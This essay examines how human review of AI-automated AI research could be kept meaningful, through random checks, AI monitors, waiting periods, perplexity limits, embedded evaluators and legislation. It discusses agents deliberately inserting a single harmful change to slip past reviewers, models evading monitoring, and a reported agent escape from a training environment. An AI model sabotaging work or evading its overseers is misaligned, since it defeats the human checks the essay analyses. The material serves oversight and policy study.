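A reviewer who picks changes at random will still find a fault that occurs often. If $s$ is the share of changes the reviewer reads, $d$ is the chance of recognizing a harmful change after reading it, and $k$ is the number of harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is about

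$$1-(1-sd)^k$$

| Harmful changes in a month | Chance of catching one if the reviewer recognizes them all | Chance if the reviewer recognizes half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 34% | 18% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% |

Random checks are a reasonable defense against sloppy agents, which repeat their mistakes, but they offer little protection against an agent that deliberately inserts one harmful change.

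An AI monitor could choose which changes the reviewer reads. If 90% of harmful changes are among the eight it selects, the reviewer's chance of reading any given harmful change rises from 4% to 90%. The reviewer then depends on the monitor, because they won't see a harmful change that it misjudges as safe.

### How often people accept bad advice

The value of $d$ depends partly on whether people question an AI system that is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists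 followed wrong suggestions too often to be a reliable last check.

Programmers can be more skeptical. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers used AI on open-source projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions because the models of early 2025 often failed to meet those projects' standards. Checking the suggestions took time, and the developers finished tasks 19% more slowly with AI than without it. A company in a hurry would be tempted to cut back on that checking.

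More recent data on coding agents suggest that many people stop checking each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention.

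Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approve harmful actions. But Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click through many requests stop paying attention to them.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in office work in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of 319 people who use AI in their jobs. People with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported doing more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first.

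Reviewers of AI research may defer less than these users because checking claims is part of their job. In the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, people found the agents' overstated or weak results, but they knew they were evaluating an AI and expected problems. Routine daily review is duller. If one change in a thousand is harmful, someone who reviews 8 a day will see a harmful one about every 125 working days, after approving hundreds of good ones.

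A company could measure how alert its reviewers are by planting known faults among the changes they review, as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners see. This would estimate $d$ for faults the company can imagine, but not for kinds of sabotage nobody has thought of.

### Why competition pushes people out

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016 that people would not stay in the position of approving what AI suggests. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers a proposal to build only "tool" AI, which gives information and leaves every action to people. Gwern gives two reasons why agents would win:

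- An agent can act without waiting for a person, so it is worth more to whoever uses it, particularly where speed matters.
- An agent can also learn better. The skill of choosing actions helps it choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem.

The second reason applies directly to AI research, where choosing the next experiment is a large part of the work. Gwern's prediction also fits what has happened since, as companies turned chatbots that suggested code into agents that write and run it. Like Weston and Foerster's claim about speed, the argument depends on whether the benefit of people's choices outweighs the delays they cause, so it becomes stronger as AI improves.

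As Amdahl's law implies, a fixed delay for human approval becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as the rest of the research gets faster. For example, two companies might each need 100 research cycles to produce their next model, with each cycle taking agents 3 days. If one company adds a day per cycle for human approval, it needs 400 days and its rival needs 300. If agents become ten times as fast, the companies need 130 and 30 days. The company with human approval is 100 days late in both cases, but in the second its rival can use those days to build three more models.

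The company could reduce the delay by letting agents start the next cycle while people review the last one, and undoing the work if the reviewers find a problem. Approval would then be more like auditing, and agents would have built more work on a bad change by the time anyone found it.

A delay of 100 days would be serious in the current market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.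 Much the same pressure leads Clark to doubt that laboratories will choose co-improvement.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and companies can easily adopt. A practice that puts a company three months behind would have to attract many recruits to make up for the delay.

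### How rules could change the incentive

If every company has to wait the same extra day, nobody loses ground by waiting. The difficulty is that each company would still gain by secretly skipping the wait. Let $G$ be what a company gains by breaking the rule, $q$ the chance that someone finds out and $F$ the penalty. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when

$$qF > G$$

If skipping human review is worth $2 billion and the chance of discovery is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. If inspectors raise the chance to 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5 billion is enough. A shared rule therefore needs both a penalty and someone who can check compliance.

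Rivals abroad make this harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the two sides don't trust each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could start alone, since slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy and fewer advanced methods to steal. This would reduce the competitive loss but not eliminate it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

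Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much AI development needs to slow down. Amodei calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

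### Pauses and waiting periods

Some companies have slowed down without waiting for a shared rule. OpenAI, for example, paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its restricted training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

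Anthropic announced a delay in November without any such incident. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic may still lose six weeks of having its next model, which matters commercially. But its research continues during the delay, and the later training run benefits from whatever that research finds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers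 from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the delay, because it changes what people work on.

Anthropic's second measure directly targets the feedback from AI to AI research. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, the company will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The purpose is to stay well short of "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

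The AI Futures Project and Gould and Bostock have each modeled the effect of such a wait if a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
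|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research goes on with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither waiting period produces a delay close to that long in these models. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), which compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

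Both of Anthropic's measures slow the research, but neither keeps people involved in it. During the wait, the older model can do as much of the work as before, with as little human review. The wait does give people time to examine a new model before it starts to shape its successor. Fourteen days is enough for some automatic tests and a first look by experts, but probably too short to find problems that appear only after a model has worked on long projects.

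### Agreed limits on capability

Waiting periods control when a company can use a model, but not how capable the model can be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could loosen these limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

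As a measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words, if the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came at position $i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set a common limit. Companies would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor their models' behavior well enough. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a model that predicts better has a lower one. Pachocki regards most training techniques as ways to harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text.

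Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan says the main problem is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Kaplan's figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of capability while o3 scored 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

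Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word that contains one, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a subtler change in training was a trick.

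Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

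Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds at the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies would concentrate on whatever the limit still allowed.

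Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more about methods that companies discover but can't yet use, because capabilities could jump quickly if a company later broke the limit or someone stole those methods. They would therefore also limit research on better pretraining methods, which would restrict the research loop directly instead of mainly restricting the models it produces, as a perplexity limit does.

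OpenAI's current proposal would slow progress at certain points, and it gives people a role, since the first limit depends on whether they can still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that the announcement doesn't state the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. In the inequality, $q$ and $F$ are still undefined.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside inspectors could supply part of what is missing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

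Two competitors adopted similar arrangements within about a month. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although the White House had also encouraged companies to take such steps.

These evaluators watch the research but don't choose its directions or approve its changes, and six people could read only a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's agents produce. They can check whether the company has its own reviewers, and whether those reviewers have enough time and sometimes refuse a change. Even after heavy redaction, they can also provide information the public would otherwise not have, such as METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled.

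Inspectors can still change what a company does, because they make it harder to break a shared rule in secret. But they currently have no shared limit to enforce, and the companies decide how much access inspectors get. Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to give inspectors access, and Lifland agrees.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, combines several of these ideas. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government could then monitor the research and slow it, backed by legal penalties that voluntary promises lack.

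The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would not have applied until the middle of 2028. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, the measures would start after the period when they are most needed.

Companies can also weaken such laws before they pass. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, and argued that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November principles go further by letting the government block both releases and internal training.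 A company's general support for regulation therefore doesn't reliably predict which rules it will accept.

Lawmakers could instead require human approval, but that would be hard to enforce. A company could comply by appointing one person to approve a thousand changes a day, and its records would look the same as if that person had read every change. An inspector can much more easily check whether a company used a new model before the 14th or the 60th day. To require useful human involvement, a law would have to specify something an inspector could test, such as how many planted faults the reviewers catch or whether a team can still reproduce an important result without AI.
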